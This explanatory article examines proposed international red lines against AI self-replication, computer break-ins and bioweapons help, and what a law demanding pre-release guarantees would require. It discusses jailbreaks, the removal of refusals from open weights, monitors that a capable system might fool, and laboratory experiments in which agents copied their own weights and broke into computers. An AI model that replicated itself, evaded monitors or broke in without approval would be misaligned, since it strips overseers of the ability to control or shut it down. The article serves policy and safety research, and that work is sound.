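# Can AI developers guarantee that their systems will not self-replicate, hack or help make bioweapons, and what would a law demanding it require?

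## Who has asked for guarantees, and why before release

A pre-release safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a developer's claim, backed by evidence, that the system will not do certain harmful things once people outside the company can use it. The developer states its assumptions and level of confidence, but need not be certain. Scientists and campaigners have asked for such guarantees since 2023, most often that a system will not set up working copies of itself on other computers without permission (self-replication), break into computer systems, or help people make biological weapons. Supporters usually tie these guarantees to red lines, which are behaviours or uses that the rules prohibit whatever their benefits. Some governments have since asked for compulsory testing before release, which is a weaker demand.

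### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The best-known models are large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist described the model then behind ChatGPT as a circuit with 175 billion parameters, trained on several hundred billion words of text. Those parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Training adjusts the weights in an enormous number of tiny steps, and nobody decides what any single weight should be. Engineers can inspect every weight of a finished model and still not know why it gives a particular answer.

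An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take actions on computers over many steps. An agent with access to a server has the means to try to copy itself, unlike a program that only returns text.

Safeguards are measures designed to block harmful behaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and monitoring use. In one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people rank answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Russell told the senators that this reduced how often models gave bad answers, including help with bioweapons, "although not to zero". A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safeguards. People who have the model's weights do not need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. In a second submission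 to the Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell called this "trivially easy" for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Negative safety properties

"The system will not copy itself" is a negative safety property, a claim that a system will not do a stated thing. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no finite number of harmless runs can prove it, because it covers every input the system might receive and every setting in which it might run. According to Russell, the ChatGPT of 2023 chose each word based on the 3,000 words before it. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10 to the power of 12,000 possible texts of that length, so even a billion tests would cover practically none of them.

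Most of those texts are gibberish, but a system that behaves well on a broad sample of them may still fail on the rest. Russell's testimony gives an example. Go-playing programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human seemed unbeatable until his research group showed that an average player could defeat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The weakness had not shown up in the programs' strong record because their usual opponents did not play that way.

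Some users of a public AI system deliberately search for its weaknesses. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that statistical error bounds are insufficient for this reason. Jailbreaks are not random errors, since attackers and security researchers find them by intensive, directed search. A model that fails on one input in a million looks excellent in a random sample but offers little protection against someone hunting for that input. Tests still have some value, because a single failure disproves the developer's guarantee, and a long record without failures supports the narrower claim that failures are rare in conditions like those of the test.

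### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

A red line can limit what people may do with an AI system or what the system itself may do, whether or not anyone asked for it. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, nine members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, including Russell, give an example of the second kind: an agent must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it meet a legitimate request. Governments mostly enforce limits on people's conduct with penalties after the fact. For technical systems, they can also impose design requirements in advance, and the council members expect rules on AI behaviour to combine both penalties and design requirements.

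Self-replication and break-ins are easy to classify as behaviours of an AI system. Help with bioweapons is harder to classify because somebody has to want the weapon. *AI governance through global red lines* still treats it as a behaviour, and requires the system to refuse every such request by design, however the user words it. Under this rule, a successful jailbreak counts as the developer's failure, whereas a rule against the use alone would let the developer point to the user who broke it. A guarantee about the behaviour therefore has to hold even when people deliberately try to make the system fail.

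Some items are hard to classify. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in 2025, lists the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" under behaviours, although it is people who release agents.

### Calls for proof of compliance, 2023–2025

On 25 July 2023, Russell asked a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee to require providers of AI systems to show that a system met specified safety criteria before they deployed or sold it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He said the same principle already applied to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and even sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him face far more regulations than AI. He called self-replication and "cyberinfiltration" unacceptable from the standpoint of technical safety, and added defamation of real people. Elsewhere in the testimony, he wrote that systems offering guidance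 on biological or chemical weapons could not stay on the market. A provider would also need a working way to shut down the system and every copy of it. Major AI companies had announced voluntary commitments four days earlier, but Russell complained that on these matters they promised only to "give significant attention".

The standard of proof in July was loose, since the system had to "demonstrably" meet the criteria. In his 6 December 2023 statement to a Senate forum on AI risk, Russell asked for "proofs". He argued that "safe" is too vague a word to regulate with, so a law should start with a few obviously unacceptable behaviours and require proof that a system will not exhibit them. His list included self-replication, infiltration of other computers, disclosure of classified information, and defamation. He described biological weapons as a risk in the same statement but did not put them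 on the list. He did not define "proofs" and also used the softer phrase "demonstrate rigorously", so it is unclear whether he would have accepted anything other than a mathematical proof. He said explicitly that meeting the requirements was necessary for a system to be safe, but not sufficient.

The next call came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of a series for Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and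 company heads, and that the officials were enthusiastic.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers all three behaviours, as well as power-seeking and deception. The signatories wanted governments to adopt the red lines and developers to show that they comply. Several of the lines limit what a system is able to do. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to carry out on its own a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. This is stricter than a promise about behaviour, because a system that could copy itself but never did would still cross the line. For weapons, the signatories set a limit of degree, asking that no system "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They accepted a broader range of evidence than Russell did. A developer must "convincingly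 demonstrate" compliance, and could do so with any of rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Six months later, participants in the same series of meetings wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot support safety guarantees for advanced systems. They asked developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It should be quantitative and strong enough to convince the scientific community. They suggested that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case for the most capable models before further training or deployment. Empirical evaluations alone might have satisfied the Beijing signatories, but under this proposal they would be only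 one part of the evidence.

The title of Russell's 2024 text for UNESCO, "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", contrasts two approaches. A developer can build a system first and then try to suppress its harmful tendencies, or choose a design from the start whose properties the developer can demonstrate. Russell's answer is the title of a London Futurists podcast episode, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. The World Economic Forum council members argued along these lines in March 2025, when they called for developers to give "high-confidence guarantees" like those in nuclear energy and aviation. They considered formal proof the "gold standard", but they allowed other approaches and mentioned safety cases as a possible condition of certification. Their nine example red lines include self-replication, break-ins and advice on weapons of mass destruction, though they added that listing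 a red line did not mean recommending it as regulation.

### The Global Call and the leaders' statement

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch. By July 2026, the campaign itself counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The signatories include employees of companies that an agreement would bind, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

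The Global Call had to stay general to attract so broad a coalition. Its organisers endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The text asks for red lines that are "clear and verifiable" but sets no standard of proof for developers. *AI governance through global red lines*, which invites its readers to join the campaign, proposes requiring "proof in advance" and a rigorous safety case. Signing the Call does not commit anyone to that proposal.

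A year later, heads of government took up part of the cause. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among them. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China.

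The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. They do not ask developers to prove that a system will not do something, and they name no prohibited behaviour, though they mention recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. A company could satisfy the request by running the tests, letting outsiders check them and publishing the results, even if they were bad. Under Russell's proposal, or that of the IDAIS scientists, the same company could not release the system until it had made its case. The governments that signed have therefore endorsed the procedure the scientists wanted, but not the condition a system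 must meet before release.

Little has come of the end-2026 deadline. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, and he gave them a year, until late 2027, to do it, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Three days earlier, governments meeting in Geneva had failed to agree on binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Global Call gives as an example of a possible red line. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they extended the talks by two years and that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

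The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are an imperfect guide to how negotiations on AI red lines would go. Military powers want autonomous weapons, but probably no government wants software copying itself across its networks, and the Global Call's organisers are counting on that shared interest. However, the Geneva talks had a defined subject and more than a decade of preparation, which negotiators on AI red lines would lack at the start.

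### Why these three behaviours

Self-replication, break-ins and weapons assistance recur in these documents more consistently than anything else. The World Economic Forum council members' criteria help explain why, since they require a red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and valid everywhere. Defamation, which Russell included in both of his lists, and discrimination fit the last criterion poorly because their legal definitions vary from country to country.

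Self-replication does well on all three. It consists of identifiable actions, such as moving weights to another machine and running them there, and few people would defend a system doing this without human approval. Breaking into computers is similarly concrete. Both also affect whether people can keep control of a system. A system is easy to switch off while it runs only on its developer's machines, but much harder once copies are running on computers the developer does not own and may not know about.

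Bioweapons assistance was included as a red line because of its severity. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The council members conceded, however, that advice on such weapons is difficult to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. A textbook chapter on virology may be useless to one reader but give another the last information they need. Any guarantee would therefore need a definition of "help" before anyone could test for it, which is hardly a problem for copying.

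### The case for acting before release

Most product law takes effect after a product has hurt someone, when a court makes the company pay. The threat of paying is meant to make companies careful, and the money is meant to compensate victims. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that this approach fails for the worst AI harms, because fines and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". The same reasoning applies to an engineered pandemic. Money can't bring back the dead, and no company could cover losses on that scale. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing them doesn't deter it any further.

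Releasing a model can be irreversible. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can withdraw it quickly, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them, and Russell regarded policing the spread of software as "essentially impossible". The developer of an open model can therefore prevent its spread only before release.

The argument for demanding guarantees before release is strongest for biological weapons, where the harm is mass death, and for self-replication that can no longer be stopped. It is weaker for many computer break-ins, because victims restore their systems from backups and insurers pay. The Beijing signatories themselves measured the harm of a cyberattack by "serious financial losses", which can be compensated with money. The case for demanding a guarantee about break-ins in advance rests on extreme cases, such as an attack on critical infrastructure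 or an agent that uses stolen access to escape its developer's control.

Holding a system back also has drawbacks, and the council members listed overly punitive enforcement among the things that could limit innovation. Supporters of requiring proof before release reply that a developer who waits too long loses time and whatever good the system would have done meanwhile, but can still release it later, whereas one who releases a catastrophic system cannot take that decision back. This argument is persuasive only where catastrophe is a real possibility, since delaying a weak model brings no safety benefit. The IDAIS participants addressed this by proposing early-warning thresholds, with light testing for models below them and a full safety case for those above.

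The demand is also meant to change what developers build. Russell expected such rules to push companies into research on predictable and controllable systems, and the council members wanted red lines that developers could not satisfy with a simple output filter. *AI governance through global red lines* goes furthest, conceding that the makers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance. It argues that regulators should still set the requirement at the level public safety needs, as they did for nuclear operators who did not yet know how to reach the required reliability. Developers about to release a model that could not meet the requirement would in effect have to start again with a different design.

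A rule that applies only at release may also come too late, because it leaves training and testing to the developer's own precautions. An agent can reach other computers during that time, and the break-ins that the 20 states' leaders had in mind involved systems getting around test safeguards. The IDAIS participants had allowed for this by suggesting that experts approve a safety case before further training as well as before deployment.

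## Stating exactly what is guaranteed, and how reliably

Nobody can test a promise that a system "will not copy itself" until the developer has defined what counts as a copy and which system and users the promise covers. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that "safe" is fairly simple to define for an aircraft but not for AI. Red lines avoid that word, but each prohibition still needs a definition precise enough for a tester to show that a system has violated it.

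### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the prohibited behaviour, the system, the users and attackers considered, the period covered, and the tolerated failure rate. If any of these is missing, the developer can excuse a failure afterwards. For example, a company whose agent broke into a server could say that its promise covered only the model without tools, or only an earlier version.

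To define the prohibited behaviour, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends drawing one boundary around conduct that is definitely acceptable and another around conduct that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. The commentary assigns this job to policymakers, regulators and experts, which is sensible because a company that writes its own definition can write one it already meets. The job is hard. For example, the commentary's trial definition of power-seeking covers any action that leaves a system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, which might include installing a useful program for a user.

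The system covered by a guarantee can be the model alone or the model with its filters, tools and monitoring. The same model behaves differently in different products, so a guarantee about a chatbot does not apply to an agent built on it. The period covered matters because users keep finding new jailbreaks and developers update their products, so a claim with no end date would soon describe an outdated version.

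The failure rate is the hardest part of a guarantee to state. Testing cannot establish a rate of zero, but if the guarantee allows some failures, a single failure no longer proves it false. How strongly a failure counts against the guarantee depends on the rate the developer claimed. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a failure at one in 10 million a year, and one happens in the first year. It is far more likely that the developer's figure was wrong than that such a rare event occurred. If the developer had instead claimed one failure in every thousand conversations, a failure in the first week would be little evidence against the claim.

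A developer who states a failure rate also assumes that failures happen more or less by chance, as earthquakes do. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a January 2026 webinar in which Russell pointed out that deliberate attacks do not happen by chance. Someone who has found a working jailbreak can use it every time. A developer can therefore state a rate for ordinary use, but for attacks it makes more sense to state how much effort failed to break the system, such as three months of work by ten specialists.

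### Defining self-replication

In the clearest case of self-replication, an agent moves its own weights to a rented server and starts the model there without approval. At the other extreme, a developer's software may start more copies of a model whenever demand rises, under rules its engineers wrote. A definition of prohibited self-replication has to include the first case and exclude the second.

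A tester can easily recognise an exact copy by comparing the files. However, a definition of self-replication limited to exact copies would miss an agent that cannot reach its own weights and instead downloads a freely available model, gives it the agent's instructions, notes and passwords, and leaves it running. The new system would carry on the agent's work after the developer had switched the original off. The definition would also miss an agent that trains a smaller model on its own answers.

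A ban on creating "similar" systems would catch these cases, but testers would need an agreed measure of similarity. Defining a copy by its purpose is more practical. Any model that the system starts on outside computers to continue the system's own work would count, whatever the model's weights. Extra copies that an agent starts through the developer's own service would not count, since the developer can still shut them down. Transferring weights to an outside computer should count even before anyone runs them, because running them takes little further effort.

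Some copying is ordinary work done with a user's permission, such as when an engineer asks an agent to install an open model on a company server. The World Economic Forum council members prohibit systems from copying themselves "autonomously", and *AI governance through global red lines* prohibits it "without human approval". Neither specifies whose approval counts, so even a thief could approve a copy. A workable rule requires approval from both someone with the right to copy the model and whoever owns or rents the destination computer. The approval should also be explicit, as the Beijing signatories asked, so that an instruction to finish a job by any means necessary would not qualify.

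The commentary's definition also includes a system improving itself without approval. Self-improvement would be better as a separate claim, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions may improve itself without copying anything, and a tester would look for quite different evidence.

### Defining a break-in

The council members define hacking as "unauthorized system access". The word "unauthorized" matters because companies hire security testers to break into their systems, usually under a written agreement that lists the machines they may attack and the dates. These testers may type the same commands as a criminal, so a log of an AI agent's actions may not show whether it was trespassing. Anyone reviewing the log also needs to know who controlled the target and what that person had allowed.

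A break-in is any access to a computer, account or data without the permission of whoever controls it, or beyond the limits of that permission. An AI agent assigned to test one server commits a break-in if it finds a password there and uses it to enter a supplier's network. Guessing a private web address, or collecting data from a public site against its terms of use, may or may not count as a break-in, and regulators would have to decide such cases one by one.

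Agents usually rely on the user to tell them whether they have permission to attack a target, and the user may be lying. If a false claim of permission were a valid excuse, an attacker would only need to claim to own the target. Under the behavioural rule in *AI governance through global red lines*, a system has to withstand users who try to trick it, so the developer would have to check who controls the target before letting an agent attack it. The agent's own mistaken belief should not excuse a break-in either, for example when it attacks a real company that it took to be part of an exercise.

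An agent could also write code for someone else to use in an attack. This is closer to weapons assistance than to trespass, because the agent has not entered any system itself, so a developer would need to give a separate guarantee against it.

Defining authorisation this way makes it harder to meet the council members' requirement of universality, that a red line be valid everywhere. An intelligence agency may have its own government's permission to enter a foreign network, but not the network owner's. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's record of discussions among 76 experts in London in December 2025, predicts that governments and companies will cite national security to escape limits meant to keep AI under control. A ban on break-ins would face the same pressure, but a definition based on the owner's permission would at least make any exemption visible.

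### Defining help with biological weapons

The council members admit that the weapons line does not meet their first criterion, clarity, because the effect of advice depends on the user. A laboratory technician and a beginner with bad intentions may ask the same question, and the system has little besides the user's word to tell them apart.

One answer is to prohibit certain kinds of content. The London participants discussed banning any response that could help malicious actors develop bioweapons, with technical barriers against generating biochemical formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences usable in making them. This is fairly easy to build into a filter, but read literally it would also block much medical work, since vaccine researchers work with the proteins of dangerous viruses. *AI governance through global red lines* has a narrower version, under which a system never gives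 an "unauthorised user" detailed and actionable assistance associated with real-world bioweapons processes. Approved researchers could keep working, but whether assistance is "actionable" still depends on the reader.

The alternative to assessing a piece of text is to measure uplift, which is how much better a group of people does at a harmful task with the system than with the other means they have. The Future Society describes such studies as comparing people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working by itself. The participants suggested these studies for measuring manipulation, but the same design works for weapons if testers use harmless stand-in tasks.

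Uplift can only be measured against a baseline. Suppose that 10% of volunteers complete a task with textbooks alone, 30% with internet access, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over textbooks, 10 over internet access and 5 over last year's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations rely on "marginal risk", the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and that AI developers choose inconsistent baselines.

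Last year's model is the most dangerous baseline. If each release adds five points and the limit is ten, no release breaks the rule, yet after six releases people do 30 points better than before. Comparing against people who have the internet but no AI avoids this. The drawback is that a developer may have to withhold help that a competitor's model already gives, which may achieve little if that model is free to download. A fixed baseline is still better for a guarantee, because otherwise one careless company would lower the standard for everyone.

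The developer also has to specify which users the claim covers. Beginners may gain a lot from basic explanations, while a trained virologist might need only one missing detail. A study of beginners would not show whether the system helps the virologist, so a developer who wants to cover both needs two claims.

### Cannot, will not, or would be stopped

A system can comply with a prohibition because it lacks the ability to violate it, because it has the ability but does not use it, or because something outside the model stops it. The published red lines mix these claims. The Beijing signatories wanted systems without the ability to copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. *AI governance through global red lines* asks for systems that are "unable" to conduct public surveillance but "refuse" requests about bioweapons. The London participants also proposed barriers, such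 as denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large cloud computing services.

Different guarantees also need different evidence. To show that a system cannot do something, testers must get it to try its best and see it fail. To show that it will not, they must observe how it behaves when it could. To show that controls would stop it, they must test those controls against a system or person trying to get past them. The developer must also decide whether attempts count as failures. If a firewall blocks an agent's attempt to copy itself, the developer has broken a promise that the agent would not try, but not a promise that the firewall would stop it.

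A "cannot" claim gives the strongest protection because it does not rely on the system's inclinations or on anyone's firewall, but it is also the one that stops being true as AI improves. Setting up a copy means moving large files, obtaining a server and installing software, all of which customers want agents to do. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A model that is good at explaining laboratory work to students has some of the knowledge a weapon-maker wants. Developers cannot easily remove these skills without spoiling the product, and each better model has more of them. For break-ins, the claim is already false for the most capable systems. The London participants described systems that find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on their own, and the 20 states' leaders cited actual cases of unauthorised access.

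| Prohibition | Cannot do it | Will not do it | Would be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Suits weaker models only | Useful support, but hard to establish | Best suited while the developer holds the weights and controls network access |
| Break-ins | No longer available for the most capable models | Best suited, since many agents need the open internet | Useful support where the agent can reach only approved computers |
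| Help with biological weapons | Suits models with little knowledge of biology | Needed, but jailbreaks can defeat refusals | Best suited together with refusals, through filters and checks on users |

The London participants warned that a capable model might get around barriers by exploiting flaws in the computers it runs on, or by persuading people to act for it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users control both the barriers and the refusals. The developer can then rely only on the claim that the model "cannot" do the harm, which stops being true as models become more capable.

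The World Economic Forum council members recommended combining a system that refrains from crossing red lines with built-in safeguards in case it does not. If a model attempts something prohibited in one task out of 1,000 and the controls miss one attempt in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. But a system capable enough to plan an escape may also be good at hiding it from the monitor, which would make the combined failure rate higher.

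### Numerical targets from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other dangerous industries set numerical risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites two examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration said in 1988 that failures preventing an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a maximum probability of one in a billion per hour of flight. Under 2020 figures from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

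AI developers seldom state exactly what they guarantee and how reliably. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has to add specified protections. A threshold specifies when safeguards become necessary, but not how often they are allowed to fail.

Russell's December 2023 statement to the Senate contained no failure rates, but he has proposed some in later talks and interviews. Mint (2026) reported him saying in New Delhi that nuclear plants in Europe must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. In a newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if one in 10 million a year is acceptable for a meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be "one in 100 million [to] one in a billion".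 In the January 2026 webinar he suggested perhaps one in 100 million a year.

The nuclear figure is uncertain. Mint names no regulation behind it, and a column by Tanit Koch in The New World gives Russell's example as one in a million. The ONR's numbers do not confirm either version because they measure a neighbour's chance of dying rather than the chance of a meltdown, and a meltdown that stays inside the reactor building may kill nobody. One in 10 million is best treated as Russell's benchmark, and anyone drafting a rule would need to find a regulation that sets it before citing it as an existing legal limit.

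Over a year, the aviation figure is looser than Russell's nuclear figure, although it looks stricter. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year would spend 8,760 hours in the air, and at one in a billion per hour, its chance of a catastrophic failure would be about one in 114,000. That is almost 90 times Russell's figure. A figure for AI also needs a unit, and for an agent with millions of users, whether the developer counts by the task, the hour or the year matters a great deal.

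Russell also uses his targets to show how far AI falls short, but his arithmetic is shaky. In the newspaper interview he called AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", whereas Mint quotes him as saying "10 to 50 million". Mint's figure fits a 10% to 50% chance of extinction divided by a limit of one in 100 million. But the company heads' estimates he relies on are guesses and usually cover no stated period, so they cannot simply be divided by a yearly limit. His argument still holds, because even a 1% risk spread over a century would be about 10,000 times his yearly limit.

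Converting the extinction target into a limit on copying or hacking requires knowing what proportion of such incidents would lead to extinction, which nobody has measured. If escaped copies were the only route to extinction and one escape in ten led to it, a target of one in 100 million a year would allow a one in 10 million chance of an escape each year. If only one escape in 1,000 did, the limit would be one in 100,000. It is also unclear from Stellar Moments' summary whether Russell meant the target for each system or for all AI together. With 100 systems in use, a shared target would be 100 times stricter for each.

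NDTV quotes him asking governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", and in the webinar he suggested that a system impersonating a human once a month might be tolerable. He says companies object that they do not know how to meet any numerical limit, and he replies that nobody would accept this from the makers of aeroplanes or medicines. The companies are right that measurement is a problem, since a threshold limits *estimated* risk and nobody has a reliable way to estimate these risks for current models. Even so, a numerical limit makes it possible to see how much evidence a developer is missing.

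### A written claim for each prohibition

The claims below describe a hypothetical product. "The system" is one named version of a model with the filters, tools, access limits and monitoring that its developer listed at release, running on the developer's own servers. "Attackers" are teams of up to ten specialists who work for three months through ordinary customer accounts, without access to the weights. "Ordinary use" is all other use by customers. Each claim assumes that nobody steals the weights, and lapses if the developer changes any part of the system. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator could choose others.

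For self-replication, the claim relies mainly on controls outside the model:

> For 12 months after release, the system will not place its weights on any computer outside the developer's control, or start any model there to continue its own work, without explicit approval from both someone with the right to copy that model and the person who owns or rents that computer. In ordinary use, the chance of even one violation across all customers during those 12 months is below one in 10 million. Attackers will not be able to cause a violation. Attempts that the controls block do not count as violations, but the developer will report them.

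The limit is Russell's nuclear benchmark, which also matches the cautious assumption that one escape in ten ends in extinction. Break-ins are more often repairable, so the next claim tolerates more of them:

> For 12 months after release, the system will not gain access to any computer, account or data without the permission of whoever controls it, or go beyond that permission. Neither a customer's false claim to have permission nor the system's belief that it is in a test excuses a break-in. In ordinary use, the system will commit fewer than one break-in per 10 million hours of agent work. Attackers will not be able to make it commit one.

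This is 100 times looser than the aviation figure. If customers ran agents for 100 million hours a year, the developer could have nearly ten break-ins a year and still meet its guarantee, and a regulator might well refuse to accept that many.

The weapons claim limits an amount of help:

> For 12 months after release, access to the system will not raise the success rate of people with a biology degree but no experience with dangerous pathogens by more than five percentage points, compared with similar people who have textbooks and the internet but no AI model. Success is measured on harmless stand-in tasks that independent experts have approved. The limit applies even if users hide their purpose or use jailbreaks that attackers have found. The developer estimates that the chance of a larger true increase is no more than one in 20.

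One in 20 is a common margin of error in studies of people, but it is much looser than the nuclear and aviation figures. A regulator who wanted to be as strict about a pandemic-scale harm would need more than trials with volunteers.

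## Testing whether a system can or will copy itself

In laboratories, researchers have gotten agents to install their own weights and start other models on another computer, nearly always by telling them to. Researchers know much less about what agents do without such instructions.

### Single steps and the whole process

An agent that escapes its developer's reach has to obtain a set of weights and a computer powerful enough to run them (or the money to rent one), install a working copy, and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures these steps separately in 20 groups of tasks. One task requires the agent to pass financial services' identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

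Scores have risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The institute cautioned that the tasks are simplified, and that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

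High scores on single steps can exaggerate what an agent can do. An agent that completes each of four independent steps in 60% of attempts would complete all four only 13% of the time. Scores also depend on how many tries the agent is allowed. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. A model can reach that mark by succeeding in 7% of single tries. Allowing ten tries is reasonable for an agent that can keep trying, but outside the laboratory one clumsy attempt might alert the cloud provider.

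Testing each step separately also misses failures that occur between steps. When Air and colleagues ran the whole process, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba took full control of the target computer in 30 of 47 runs. The second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, started in only 15 of those 30.

Low scores can also mislead. An agent that breaks into a computer does not need to pass an identity check or pay a cloud provider, so failing those tasks would not show that it cannot replicate. Some agents in the same experiment downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from their own machine, although the researchers had not suggested this. To claim that a system cannot copy itself, a developer would have to rule out every route, including those the test designers did not think of.

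### The Fudan University experiments

Starting in late 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five of ten. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama failed to identify what making a copy involved, and in one failed trial an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a conflict with the new one.

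The test environment gave the agents a lot of help. Their working folder already contained the weights and code, and the machine had enough graphics processors (the chips that run large models) to run both the original and the copy. The team had first seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but moved the experiment to a single isolated machine for safety.

The follow-up was broader and somewhat harder. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) required each agent to set up its copy in a separate container, a walled-off part of a server that works much like its own computer. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded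 in 30%. The researchers again told the agents to replicate. They also supplied the login details for claiming the container, which came with a graphics processor and basic software, though the agents had to find and install some missing programs themselves.

The Beijing signatories drew their red line at systems able to copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. In both Fudan studies, a human ordered the copy and provided the computer. Air and colleagues point out that the agents in the 2025 experiment already had access to the target. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat that experiment as weak evidence because it left out obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The claim that the systems had crossed the red line was therefore too strong. The Fudan team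 did establish that mid-sized public models could install a working copy of themselves when someone gave them a suitable machine.

That was still more than the leading companies had reported. OpenAI and Google had rated the replication risk of their o1 and Gemini 1.0 models as low, using tests in which the agent installed a small public model instead of itself. Pan and colleagues argue that these tests did not bring out the models' full ability, and published their own agent software so that others could check their result. The companies' models may well have been able to do more than the reports showed, but Pan and colleagues did not test them.

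Uuk and colleagues weigh the 2025 Fudan result against RepliBench, which they read as weak evidence that models fall short of replication. They rate the evidence overall as "speculative", which describes its quality and direction, not the probability that a system will replicate. Their review came out in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so it omits the most informative experiment so far.

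### Breaking in and copying, 2026

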